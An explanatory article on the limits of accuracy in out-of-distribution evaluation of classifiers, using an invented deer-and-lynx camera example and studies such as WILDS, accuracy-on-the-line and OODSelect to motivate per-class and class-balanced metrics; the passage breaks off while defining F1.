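# Why accuracy alone misleads in out-of-distribution evaluation, and which metrics complement it

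## What accuracy measures, and the kinds of data it is tested on

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests a machine-learning model on data unlike the data from which it learned. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list: a species for a photograph, "tumour" or "no tumour" for a piece of tissue, "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, then run it on a test set, a separate collection of labelled examples. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. It is easy to compute and to compare between models, but most of its problems arise because it is an average.

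Test inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), meaning that every pairing of an input X with a label Y has the same probability in both. Data that breaks this equality is out-of-distribution (OOD), which includes both shifted known-class inputs and unknown-class inputs. A shifted known-class input, such as a deer in fog, still has a correct label on the classifier's list. An unknown-class input, such as an animal the classifier has no name for, belongs to a class missing from the list, so every label the classifier can give is wrong.

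### A running example

A hypothetical wildlife-camera classifier labels photographs as deer or lynx. Its developers trained it on photographs from one set of sites, and they test it on 1,000 new photographs from those sites and 1,000 from new sites. All counts in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Test set | Deer labelled correctly | Lynx labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
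| Old sites (ID) | 882 of 900 (98%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 950 of 1,000 = 95.0% |
| New sites (OOD) | 931 of 950 (98%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 941 of 1,000 = 94.1% |

At the new sites, the classifier mislabels four out of five lynx, but its accuracy drops by less than one point. Anyone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that it works well there.

### Four ways in which test data can differ

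With **changed appearance**, the classes stay the same but look different. For example, a new site may have denser vegetation, or its camera may take grainier pictures at night. This is usually called covariate shift, which Tamang and colleagues define as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, unchanged. In their example, the training data shows a dog on grass, and the test data shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Camera traps are prone to this shift because each camera photographs a single scene. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that Beery and colleagues found in 2018 that models learn to associate species with the background and lighting of particular stations. It also cites a model trained on US images whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species.

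A medical case isolates the effect better. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, include small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Half of the patches in every test set contain tumour, so the balance of classes cannot explain any drop. Accuracy was 93.2% at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 70.3% at an unseen one. The unseen hospital's slides might simply have been harder, so the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine: accuracy went from 71.0% to 82.9%. Most likely, then, a good part of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Accuracy did reveal this failure, and plainly. (The size of the drop is not typical, since Koh and colleagues picked datasets that showed large ones.)

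**Changed prevalence.** Prevalence is the share of a test set that belongs to a given class or group. Lynx make up a tenth of the photographs at the old sites and a twentieth at the new ones, and a screening programme sees a smaller share of ill patients than a specialist clinic does. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formally describes the pure case, in which P(Y) changes but each class looks the same. This is most commonly called label shift, though *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) also lists "prior probability shift" and "target shift".

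Shifts of this kind can be large even where the camera never moves. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tracks 546 camera traps over successive intervals of about a month or longer. For each camera, it sums the absolute changes in every species' share between neighbouring intervals, then averages these sums. The score ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for complete turnover. One camera scored 0.77 and another 0.12. The invented move from 10% to 5% lynx would score 0.10, which is mild by the standard of real cameras.

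**Changed mix of groups.** A group is a subset of inputs that share a class, some other attribute, or both, such as lynx at night. If the new cameras fire mostly after dark, the share of night pictures rises although the species and their numbers may be the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe the training and test data as two mixtures of the same groups in different proportions:

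P_train = Σ α_g P_g and P_test = Σ β_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of inputs and labels within group g, and α_g and β_g are the group's shares of the training and test mixtures. When the groups are the classes, the shift is a change in class prevalence. The framework also covers attributes that accompany a class in training but not in the test, as when nearly all the lynx in the training images stand in snow, and attributes that never appear in training, where α_g is zero. In that last case, a change in the mix of groups is hard to distinguish from a change in appearance.

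**Unknown classes.** A wildlife-camera classifier whose only labels are deer and lynx will label a fox as one or the other. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic shift and use nearly the same example, a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fox.

Authors define that last term differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it for the appearance of classes absent from training. Tamang and colleagues formally define it as any change in P(Y | X). *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for any difference in the distribution of labels, which taken literally would include a fall in the number of lynx. A claim about "OOD performance" therefore means little unless its author says whether the inputs belonged to known or unknown classes.

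Real data rarely change in only one way. Jeon and colleagues found that background and species mix both shifted over time at the same cameras. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* cites critics who consider covariate shift or label shift alone too narrow an assumption for common tasks. The invented new sites also combine two changes, because they have fewer lynx and the classifier recognises those lynx less often.

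### Accuracy as a weighted average

Split a test set into groups so that each input falls into exactly one. Let n be the number of inputs, n_g the number in group g, and c_g the number in group g that receive the correct label. Then

accuracy = Σ c_g / n = Σ (n_g / n) × (c_g / n_g)

The first factor, n_g / n, is the group's prevalence, and the second is the accuracy within the group. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by prevalence. At the new sites that gives 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%. The identity holds for a split by species, camera or time of day, but not for overlapping groups, such as comments that mention women and comments that mention Muslims, because a comment that mentions both would count twice.

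The formula shows why small groups can fail unnoticed. With lynx at 5% of the photographs, a ten-point drop in lynx accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. If the classifier got every lynx wrong, it would still score 93.1%. A program that always answered "deer" would score 95.0% at the new sites, more than the real classifier does.

Real datasets are often more lopsided than two animals in a 95-to-5 ratio. In Jeon and colleagues' benchmark, the two most common classes make up about 71% of a camera's images on average. Partly for this reason, they score models by balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The camera-trap dataset in *WILDS* has 182 labels. "Empty" covers 34% of the images and the ten most common labels cover 69%, which leaves the other 172 with less than 0.2% each on average. Medical data can be even more lopsided. In one chest X-ray collection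 used by Yang and colleagues, the smallest group has 574 of some 338,000 training images. If the test set had the same mix, a model could misclassify every image in that group and its accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

On the *WILDS* camera dataset, a standard model's accuracy fell from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on unfamiliar ones, while its macro-F1, a score that counts each species equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Koh and colleagues treat macro-F1 as the main result on this dataset because protected species are rare by definition and are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

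A change of mix can also cancel a loss of skill. Write π_g and a_g for a group's prevalence and accuracy at the old sites, and π′_g and a′_g for the same quantities at the new ones. The difference between the two overall accuracies splits into two sums:

change in accuracy = Σ (π′_g − π_g) × a_g + Σ π′_g × (a′_g − a_g)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix if skill had stayed the same. The share of deer, which are easy, rises by five points and the share of lynx, which are hard, falls by five, so accuracy would rise by 1.5 points, from 95.0% to 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 68% = 96.5%. The second sum is the effect of lost skill. Deer contribute nothing to it, and lynx contribute 0.05 × (20% − 68%) = −2.4 points, or 24 more mislabelled lynx than with the old skill. Together, the two sums give the 0.9-point drop in the table.

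The split depends on which change is applied first. If the skill changes first, while lynx are still a tenth of the photographs, accuracy falls by 4.8 points to 90.2%, and the change of mix then raises it by 3.9 points. Both versions are arithmetically correct, but the second term in the version with the new prevalences has the advantage of counting mistakes in the test set at hand. In either case, the overall drop is small because two larger changes partly cancel.

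Something similar happens between two OOD test sets. Koh and colleagues tested the same camera-trap models on two groups of unfamiliar cameras, one reserved for tuning and one for the final test. Accuracy was lower on the first group (62.7% against 71.6%), but macro-F1 was higher (37.4 against 31.0). They attribute the accuracy difference partly to empty frames, which were less common in the first group. The two sets do not contain exactly the same species, and macro-F1 averages only over the species present, so the difference in macro-F1 is not a clean measure of skill either. Still, accuracy differs by nine points between two random draws of cameras, and the accuracies alone don't show how much of that difference reflects recognition of animals.

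Whoever assembles a test set also determines how much each class counts toward overall accuracy, sometimes without meaning to. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for Fergus's own classifier of African animals on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of them from its training sources. The test set was capped at 1,000 images of each species per dataset. Fergus notes that the overall figure depends on the composition of the sample, and that the accuracy for each species is the more transferable measure. The same model's average accuracy would probably be different on a reserve with its own proportions of impala and aardvark.

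### Inputs with no right answer

Suppose the new sites also produce 250 photographs of foxes, and the classifier labels every one deer or lynx. It now gets 941 of 1,250 photographs right, so accuracy falls to 75.3%. The classifier is still right on 94.1% of the deer and lynx, but foxes make up a fifth of the photographs and it gets all of them wrong, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 94.1%. Even a perfect classifier of deer and lynx could not exceed 80%. Accuracy would also be 75.3% if the 250 extra errors were on deer instead of foxes. The two faults need different remedies, because more training on deer and lynx would not give the classifier a label for foxes.

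The alternative is to leave unknown-class inputs out of the test. Accuracy then stays at 94.1%, and the foxes are not counted. Both camera-trap studies did this. Koh and colleagues removed test images of any class absent from training, and Fergus sampled only images whose label corresponded to a class his model was trained to recognize. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure recognition of known species at new places, but it means that the 71.6% and the 90.1% describe only shifted inputs from known classes. They don't measure how often an unknown-class input would set off a false alert.

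### Confidence scores and rejection

A classifier does not have to answer every time. Most classifiers produce, along with the label, something that can serve as a confidence score: a number attached to a prediction, where higher means that the system treats the prediction as more trustworthy. A standard choice is the maximum softmax probability. The classifier computes a raw score η_c for each class c, the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest of them is the confidence:

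s(x) = max_c [ exp(η_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(η_k / τ) ]

The sum runs over all classes k, and τ, the temperature, controls how much the resulting probabilities differ. With τ = 1, raw scores of 3 for deer and 1 for lynx give "deer" with confidence 0.88. The operator then picks a threshold, and the system rejects (declines to label) any input whose confidence falls below it. Fergus's alerting software works roughly this way, and by default sends no alert for a detection with confidence under 0.50. The same threshold would never reject an input to the deer-and-lynx classifier, because the larger of two probabilities that add up to one is never below 0.50. The probabilities for deer and lynx add up to one even when the animal is a fox, and the formula allows the classifier to label it with confidence 0.9.

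Accuracy also has no category for a rejection, where the model declines to answer. SpeciesNet, a Google classifier with more than 2,000 labels, returns a broader label such as "bovidae family" when it is uncertain of the species. In Fergus's comparison, it named a species in 57% of images (its coverage, if only a species name counts as an answer) and was correct in 93.6% of those. It gave a correct broader label for another 31.7% of images. Fergus's alerts work only from a list of species, so he scored all broader labels as errors, which put SpeciesNet's accuracy at 53.0%. That scoring makes sense for a ranger waiting for an alert. An ecologist sorting a season's photographs might well prefer "bovidae" to a wrong species, but both count equally as errors under this scoring.

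## How far accuracy predicts robustness, and what pooling OOD data conceals

Accuracy can hide how a classifier fails and still be a good guide for choosing between classifiers. A model that beats another on familiar data usually also beats it on shifted data from the same classes, which is the only kind of OOD data this section covers. Researchers have found this pattern across thousands of models, and many have inferred from it that harmful spurious correlations are rare. A spurious correlation, such as one between snow and lynx, helps a model on its training data but misleads it elsewhere. The evidence for the pattern is strong, but the inference is much weaker because the pattern describes averages over whole OOD test sets.

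### Accuracy-on-the-line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied a range of distribution shifts. For each shift, they trained many models on the same ID data, tested every model on an ID and an OOD test set, and plotted one point per model. Across more than 3,000 models, the points for most shifts fell close to a rising straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD results that the line accounts for. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of the test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. It was 0.984 for satellite images, even though the OOD score was the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

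Older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Training longer or on more ID data only moved a model along that line.

The straight line appears most clearly after a transformation of both axes. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The probit transform Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy between 0 and 1 into a number between minus and plus infinity: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. Accuracy-on-the-line then means that, for every model in some family,

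OOD accuracy ≈ Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset)

Miller and colleagues conjecture that this holds to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on ID data alone, for the re-collected CIFAR-10 test set and several other shifts.

One reason for the transform is that accuracy has a ceiling. A straight line through raw accuracies can hold only over a limited range, since it would eventually predict more than 100%. Another comes from a simple case that Miller and colleagues analyse mathematically. Take two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, whose inputs scatter around the centres μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The probit transform undoes the Φ and leaves θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), which is linear in μ. Now let the shift move the centre to αμ +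 βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and multiply the scatter by γ. Substituting gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The final factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine shrinks roughly as 1/√d and the classifiers fall along a line with slope α/γ.

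The argument holds only if Δ is independent of the classifiers. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a shift that makes the relation between ID and OOD accuracy highly non-linear.

Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy did not follow a clear linear trend. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theory predicted. On the lymph-node patches from *WILDS*, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the unseen hospital. On the *WILDS* camera traps, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

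Even a perfect line leaves the size of the drop open. Suppose two invented shifts put every model exactly on a line with slope 1, with offsets of −0.5 and −1.5:

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, offset −0.5 | OOD accuracy, offset −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.4% | 25.5% |
| 95% | 87.4% | 55.8% |
| 99% | 96.6% | 79.6% |

In both columns, ID accuracy ranks the models in the same order as OOD accuracy, and the correlation between the two on the probit scale is exactly 1. Yet a model with 95% ID accuracy loses 8 points under one shift and 39 under the other. Finding the slope and offset of the linear fit for each shift requires labelled OOD data.

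### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy by itself brings better OOD accuracy, a training method that raises OOD accuracy may have done nothing specific to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but only because it started ten points higher.

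Their remedy is to measure each model against the trend. They fit a baseline β to models trained without any robustness technique, so that β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with ID accuracy x. Effective robustness is the distance above or below it:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

A method could raise effective robustness, ρ, while making a model worse on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, τ, which is the model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive. Adversarial training teaches a model on images altered to fool it. On a test of small changes between video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the ordinary models did better on the shifted frames.

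Across 204 ImageNet models, training on far more varied data was almost the only thing that raised accuracy on natural shifts above the level predicted from standard test accuracy, and it helped only sometimes. On ImageNetV2, a re-collected ImageNet test set, one model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same images scored 0.23 points below its predicted accuracy.

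Effective robustness is a difference between overall accuracies, so a change in prevalence can distort it. In the running example, a program that labels every photograph "deer" cannot recognise a lynx, yet it scores 90.0% at the old sites and 95.0% at the new ones. Suppose the baseline from other models rises with old-site accuracy and passes through the real classifier's results, 95.0% at the old sites and 94.1% at the new ones. At 90% old-site accuracy, the baseline must then be below 94.1%, so the program's effective robustness is more than 0.9 points.

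### ID accuracy compared with other predictors

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of the pattern in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took networks of nine architectures already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on new tasks, and evaluated more than 31,000 of the resulting networks on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Of the measurements made on ID data, classification error best predicted how the networks ranked on the OOD data. Error on artificially corrupted images and error under adversarial attack also correlated with OOD error, but they added little to the prediction once ID error was known.

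Wenzel and colleagues plotted networks' ID accuracy against their OOD accuracy and found four typical patterns across pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy. On others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy varied widely in OOD accuracy, all networks did badly on the OOD data whatever their ID accuracy, or the points formed a cloud with no clear trend. They never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose, and they concluded that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy. However, their results don't support the idea that the same linear relationship holds for all datasets.

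Their averages also show that the nine architectures ranked in nearly the same order on ID and OOD data, even though each one's error was 26 to 30 percentage points higher on OOD data. The best architecture had 10.1% error on ID data and 36.4% on OOD data, and the worst had 14.5% and 44.3%.

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. In a factor analysis, calibration error was largely separate from classification error. Calibration error also carried over from ID to OOD data less well than any other measurement, so a model with trustworthy confidence scores on familiar inputs may well lack them on shifted ones. Its relationship with accuracy varied by dataset, with better OOD accuracy accompanying higher calibration error on one camera-trap dataset and lower calibration error on satellite images. Someone who picks the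 most accurate model therefore cannot assume that its confidence scores will be reliable enough to decide which predictions to reject.

Wenzel and colleagues found that error on other OOD datasets for the same task predicted OOD error better than ID error did, and they call it the most reliable basis they found for choosing a model. Results carry over less well between shifts with different origins. Taori and colleagues found that models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions, such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A model's robustness to these corruptions is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour on newly collected photographs.

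#### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Developers often lack labels for OOD data, but a related pattern called "agreement-on-the-line" may help. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) credits the pattern to Baek and colleagues. Agreement is the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, right or wrong, so developers can compute it on unlabelled data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement on ID data and agreement on OOD data correlate across neural networks, much as accuracies do. If the agreement and accuracy lines have the same slope and offset, a developer can fit the agreement line without OOD labels and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy.

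The estimate is reliable only if that condition holds, which the unlabelled data can't confirm. For example, two models that both label a lynx in undergrowth as a deer agree perfectly, even though both are wrong. The method also estimates overall accuracy, so a perfect estimate for the running example would be 94.1%.

### Why a line does not make shortcuts rare

In-distribution and OOD accuracy can correlate across models even when all the models rely on the same shortcut. If every model uses snow to recognise lynx, every model loses accuracy where there is no snow, but those that were better at everything else stay ahead. The shortcut then lowers the line relating the two accuracies without weakening the correlation. A shortcut can also still work in the OOD set. If most lynx at the new sites also stand in snow, a model that relies on snow does well there overall but tends to miss the few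 lynx that don't.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where OOD performance falls as ID performance rises, a pattern Wenzel and colleagues never observed. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the finding to a more diverse selection of models, which may explain the difference. If so, a study that trains its networks in similar ways could miss a trade-off that is possible on the dataset it uses.

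The more common situation may be a reversal inside a dataset that looks well behaved as a whole. Add two invented models to the running example, with the original classifier as model C:

| Model | Accuracy at old sites | Deer correct at new sites | Lynx correct at new sites | Accuracy at new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0% | 875 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 90.5% |
| B | 93.0% | 903 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 92.3% |
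| C | 95.0% | 931 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 94.1% |

Models that are more accurate at the old sites are also more accurate at the new ones. But as accuracy at the old sites rises, accuracy on lynx at the new sites falls from 60% to 20%, so a park that wanted to monitor lynx would do best with the model that ranks last overall.

### OODSelect

In the table above, the species labels reveal which photographs to separate out. Salaudeen and colleagues wanted to find such subsets when no label or other annotation marks them. Their method, OODSelect, searches an OOD test set for a subset on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy:

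1. They train a large and varied population of models on the ID data, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, and record each model's ID accuracy on held-out data.
2. They run every model on every OOD example and store the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 if it does not.
3. A selection vector s has one entry per example, 1 to include it and 0 to leave it out. With S examples selected, the accuracy of model i on the subset is Σ_j Z_ij s_j / S.
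4. They look for the s that makes the correlation across models between ID accuracy and subset accuracy, both probit-transformed, as low as possible for a given S.

An exhaustive search is out of the question, because even a few thousand images have far too many subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and minimise

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ × (S − Σ_j s_j)²

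by gradient descent. The second term penalises a selection whose total size strays from S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure does not guarantee the lowest possible correlation, nor that a subset with a negative one exists.

For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image had any abnormal finding, then tested on a fifth, the OOD set of 71,433 images. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. In Terra Incognita, a camera-trap dataset with ten kinds of animal, the correlation was 0.89 for all the images from an unseen location and −0.77 for 1,000 of them. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must recognise sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only about 6%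 of the images.

These correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line and which a few extreme models can dominate. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Salaudeen and colleagues report both, and their detailed results for selected subsets are less uniform than the headline figures:

| OOD set | Pearson, whole set | Subset | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
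|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 30,000 (42%) | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Lymph-node patches, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

For 55,000 X-rays, the detailed figure is −0.46 rather than −0.60, but both are negative. Salaudeen and colleagues say that outliers do not change their conclusions, which is convincing for the X-rays and the online comments. For hospital 5 and PACS, however, the two measures have opposite signs, so a minority of extreme models most likely produces the negative Pearson correlation.

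The same caution applies to the positive correlations for whole sets. Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend for lymph-node patches, but Salaudeen and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.80 at hospital 5, where the rank correlation is only 0.48. A population that includes some very poor models can produce a high Pearson correlation even if ID accuracy is a poor guide to how the good ones rank.

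### Whether a subset chosen to reverse the trend proves anything

An obvious objection to OODSelect is that a search free to choose from tens of thousands of images will find some on which the better models happened to do worse. The theory behind accuracy-on-the-line assumes that the shift is chosen without knowledge of the models, and OODSelect breaks that assumption by design. Taori and colleagues illustrate the effect of such choices with ImageNet-A, a test set containing only images that one particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score near chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. This sharp bend in the trend comes from how the images were selected. Wenzel and colleagues likewise warn against drawing general conclusions from adversarially constructed test sets.

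In their controls, Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets generally kept the positive correlation of the full set, so using fewer images does not by itself reverse the correlation. To test whether OODSelect merely finds hard images, they also selected the images that the most models misclassified. The correlation was mostly near zero for small subsets of this kind, as expected if nearly every model fails on nearly every image, leaving little variation to correlate. This control is less conclusive for the larger subsets. Among the 2,500 most misclassified patches from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74, a stronger reversal than OODSelect achieved at that size.

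In the most important control, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models into three groups, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to tune the method and 20% to compute the reported correlations. The reversal held in the last group, where it should have vanished if the subset merely exploited accidents in the first. It also held, though its strength changed, when they kept whole architecture families apart, for example by using one family to select the X-rays and another to test them. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the strongest results. Something about those images makes models that do better on the ID data do worse on them.

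It is less clear what that something is, because the split divides the models and not the images. The final models are tested on the same X-rays that the search picked out, so the result supports a claim about those X-rays, but a hospital would want to know which of next year's patients it applies to. To test this, one could derive a description from half the images, such as a diagnosis or a type of scanner, and check whether the reversal appears among images in the other half that fit it.

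The available descriptions of these subsets are limited. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images were labelled "Pleural Other" (a category of conditions of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% overall. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race. For the photographic datasets, language models generated descriptions such as "motion blur" and "frost", but Salaudeen and colleagues found this approach inconsistent.

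The size of a subset can also mislead. In the invented example, suppose that all three models recognise the same 875 deer. Together, those deer and the 50 lynx make up 92.5% of the test set, and accuracy on them still falls from 97.8% for model A to 95.7% for model C, even though only the lynx cause the reversal. The same may be true of the 55,000 X-rays. Far fewer images could be responsible for the fall in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that better models do worse on three quarters of patients. For accuracy on the whole set to rise by one point while accuracy on the subset falls, accuracy on the remaining 23% of images has to rise by more than 1/0.23, or 4.3 points.

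The reversal could also come from labelling rather than spurious correlations. If a test image has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. Differences in labelling practice would have a similar effect, and the chest X-ray collections do differ in their annotation guidelines. A model that had learned the ID guidelines thoroughly would lose points wherever the fifth collection followed other rules. A reversal caused by labelling would persist across new models and architectures, so the controls on models can't exclude it.

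Results from vision-language models count somewhat against this explanation. These models learn from images paired with text and can classify images "zero-shot", using the names of the classes, without training on the benchmark. Their ID and OOD accuracies correlated positively on the OODSelect subsets. The lowest correlation for each dataset was 0.62 for VLCS (everyday objects), 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for chest X-rays and 1.00 for lymph-node patches. If bad labels alone caused the reversal, vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should also have had lower OOD accuracy. The reversal seems to depend on training on the ID data.

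Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading these figures as evidence that vision-language models resist spurious correlations. These models were not trained specifically on either set, so both may be OOD. Alternatively, since many of these datasets are public, the models may have already seen all the images, which would make both sets in-distribution. On a smaller scale, Miller and colleagues similarly found that ImageNet models applied zero-shot to CIFAR-10 followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller drop between the original test set and its re-collected version.

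The preprint's abstract calls the positive correlation "often an artifact" of pooling different kinds of OOD example, but in the NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write more moderately that it "can be an artifact". The controls support the second wording well. They show that a pooled test set can have a high overall correlation and still contain large, repeatable reversals, so a high correlation doesn't show that spurious correlations are rare. It is still unknown how often spurious correlations cause these reversals.

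### How noisy labels can reverse the trend

Researchers can establish causes more directly by building the suspected fault into the training data. Sanyal and colleagues did this with a training set of satellite images in which the region of the world was spuriously linked to the type of object. They added random label errors with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks in various configurations.

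Among networks that fitted the noisy training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated. With clean labels the correlation was positive, despite the same spurious link. It was also positive, though weaker, when the labels were noisy but the networks had not fitted all of them, for instance because training stopped early. In this setting, the spurious correlation reversed the trend only when the networks also memorised wrong labels. In a version of the experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was positive at low noise and negative at high noise.

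To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the class, since the relevant features point to the right answer. Those details do little harm on ID data and can do a lot when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under a shift that affects only irrelevant features. Let k be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, τ and M the smallest and largest absolute weights it gives them, and σ the spread of the shift. Let γ measure how far the average shift pushes against those weights, and let C be the largest score that the classifier gives to any input it labels positive. If C is at most kτγ, the shift turns a positive label into a negative one with probability at least

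1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The bound approaches 1 as k grows. More training data does not necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of label errors a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

A label error rate of one half is extreme, and the researchers added the spurious links themselves, so these experiments show that the reversal can happen, but not how common it is. They do suggest checking, before trusting ID accuracy as a guide, whether the models have reached perfect accuracy on training labels known to contain errors.

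### Choosing benchmarks by their correlation

If a benchmark's OOD set preserves the spurious correlations in the training data, a model that relies on them scores well both in and out of distribution, so the benchmark rewards the reliance it was meant to detect. Salaudeen and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical analysis from 2025 in which Salaudeen and other co-authors ask whether benchmarks with accuracy-on-the-line are misspecified and suggest prioritizing datasets without it. OODSelect produces such datasets by selecting subsets of existing ones.

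The advice suits a developer who wants to know whether a method removes reliance on shortcuts, since a benchmark can't show this if ordinary accuracy gains are enough to improve the score. It is less useful for choosing a model to deploy, because deployment inputs aren't selected to make accurate models fail, and on the pooled data ID accuracy is still the best predictor of OOD accuracy available without labelled OOD examples. A sensible compromise is to report accuracy on the whole OOD set and on any subset that matters for the application, starting with individual classes, since every test set already includes class labels.

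## Class-balanced scores for rare classes

Reporting accuracy for each class separately reveals the failure on lynx. With hundreds of classes, or fifty models to choose between, the list of accuracies gets too long to use, so researchers also use scores that summarize all the classes in one number without letting the common ones dominate. These scores combine the classes in different ways, and some change when the class proportions change, even if nothing else does. They suit shifted inputs from known classes, because an input from outside the known classes doesn't count towards any class's score.

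### Recall and precision

For each class k, let n_k be the number of test inputs that truly belong to it, m_k the number that the classifier labels k, and c_k the number that appear in both counts. Then

recall R_k = c_k / n_k and precision P_k = c_k / m_k

Recall is the share of actual lynx that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its "lynx" labels that are correct. At the new sites, the classifier finds 10 of the 50 lynx and mislabels 19 deer as lynx, so its lynx recall is 20% and its lynx precision is 10/29, or 34%. At the old sites, lynx recall was 68% and lynx precision was 68/86, or 79%. Deer recall is 98% in both places.

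Inputs from unknown classes can lower a known class's precision but not its recall. If the classifier also labels 100 foxes "lynx", lynx precision drops to 10/129, about 8%, while lynx recall stays at 20%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1_k = 2 P_k R_k / (P_k + R_k) = 2c_k / (m_k + n_k)

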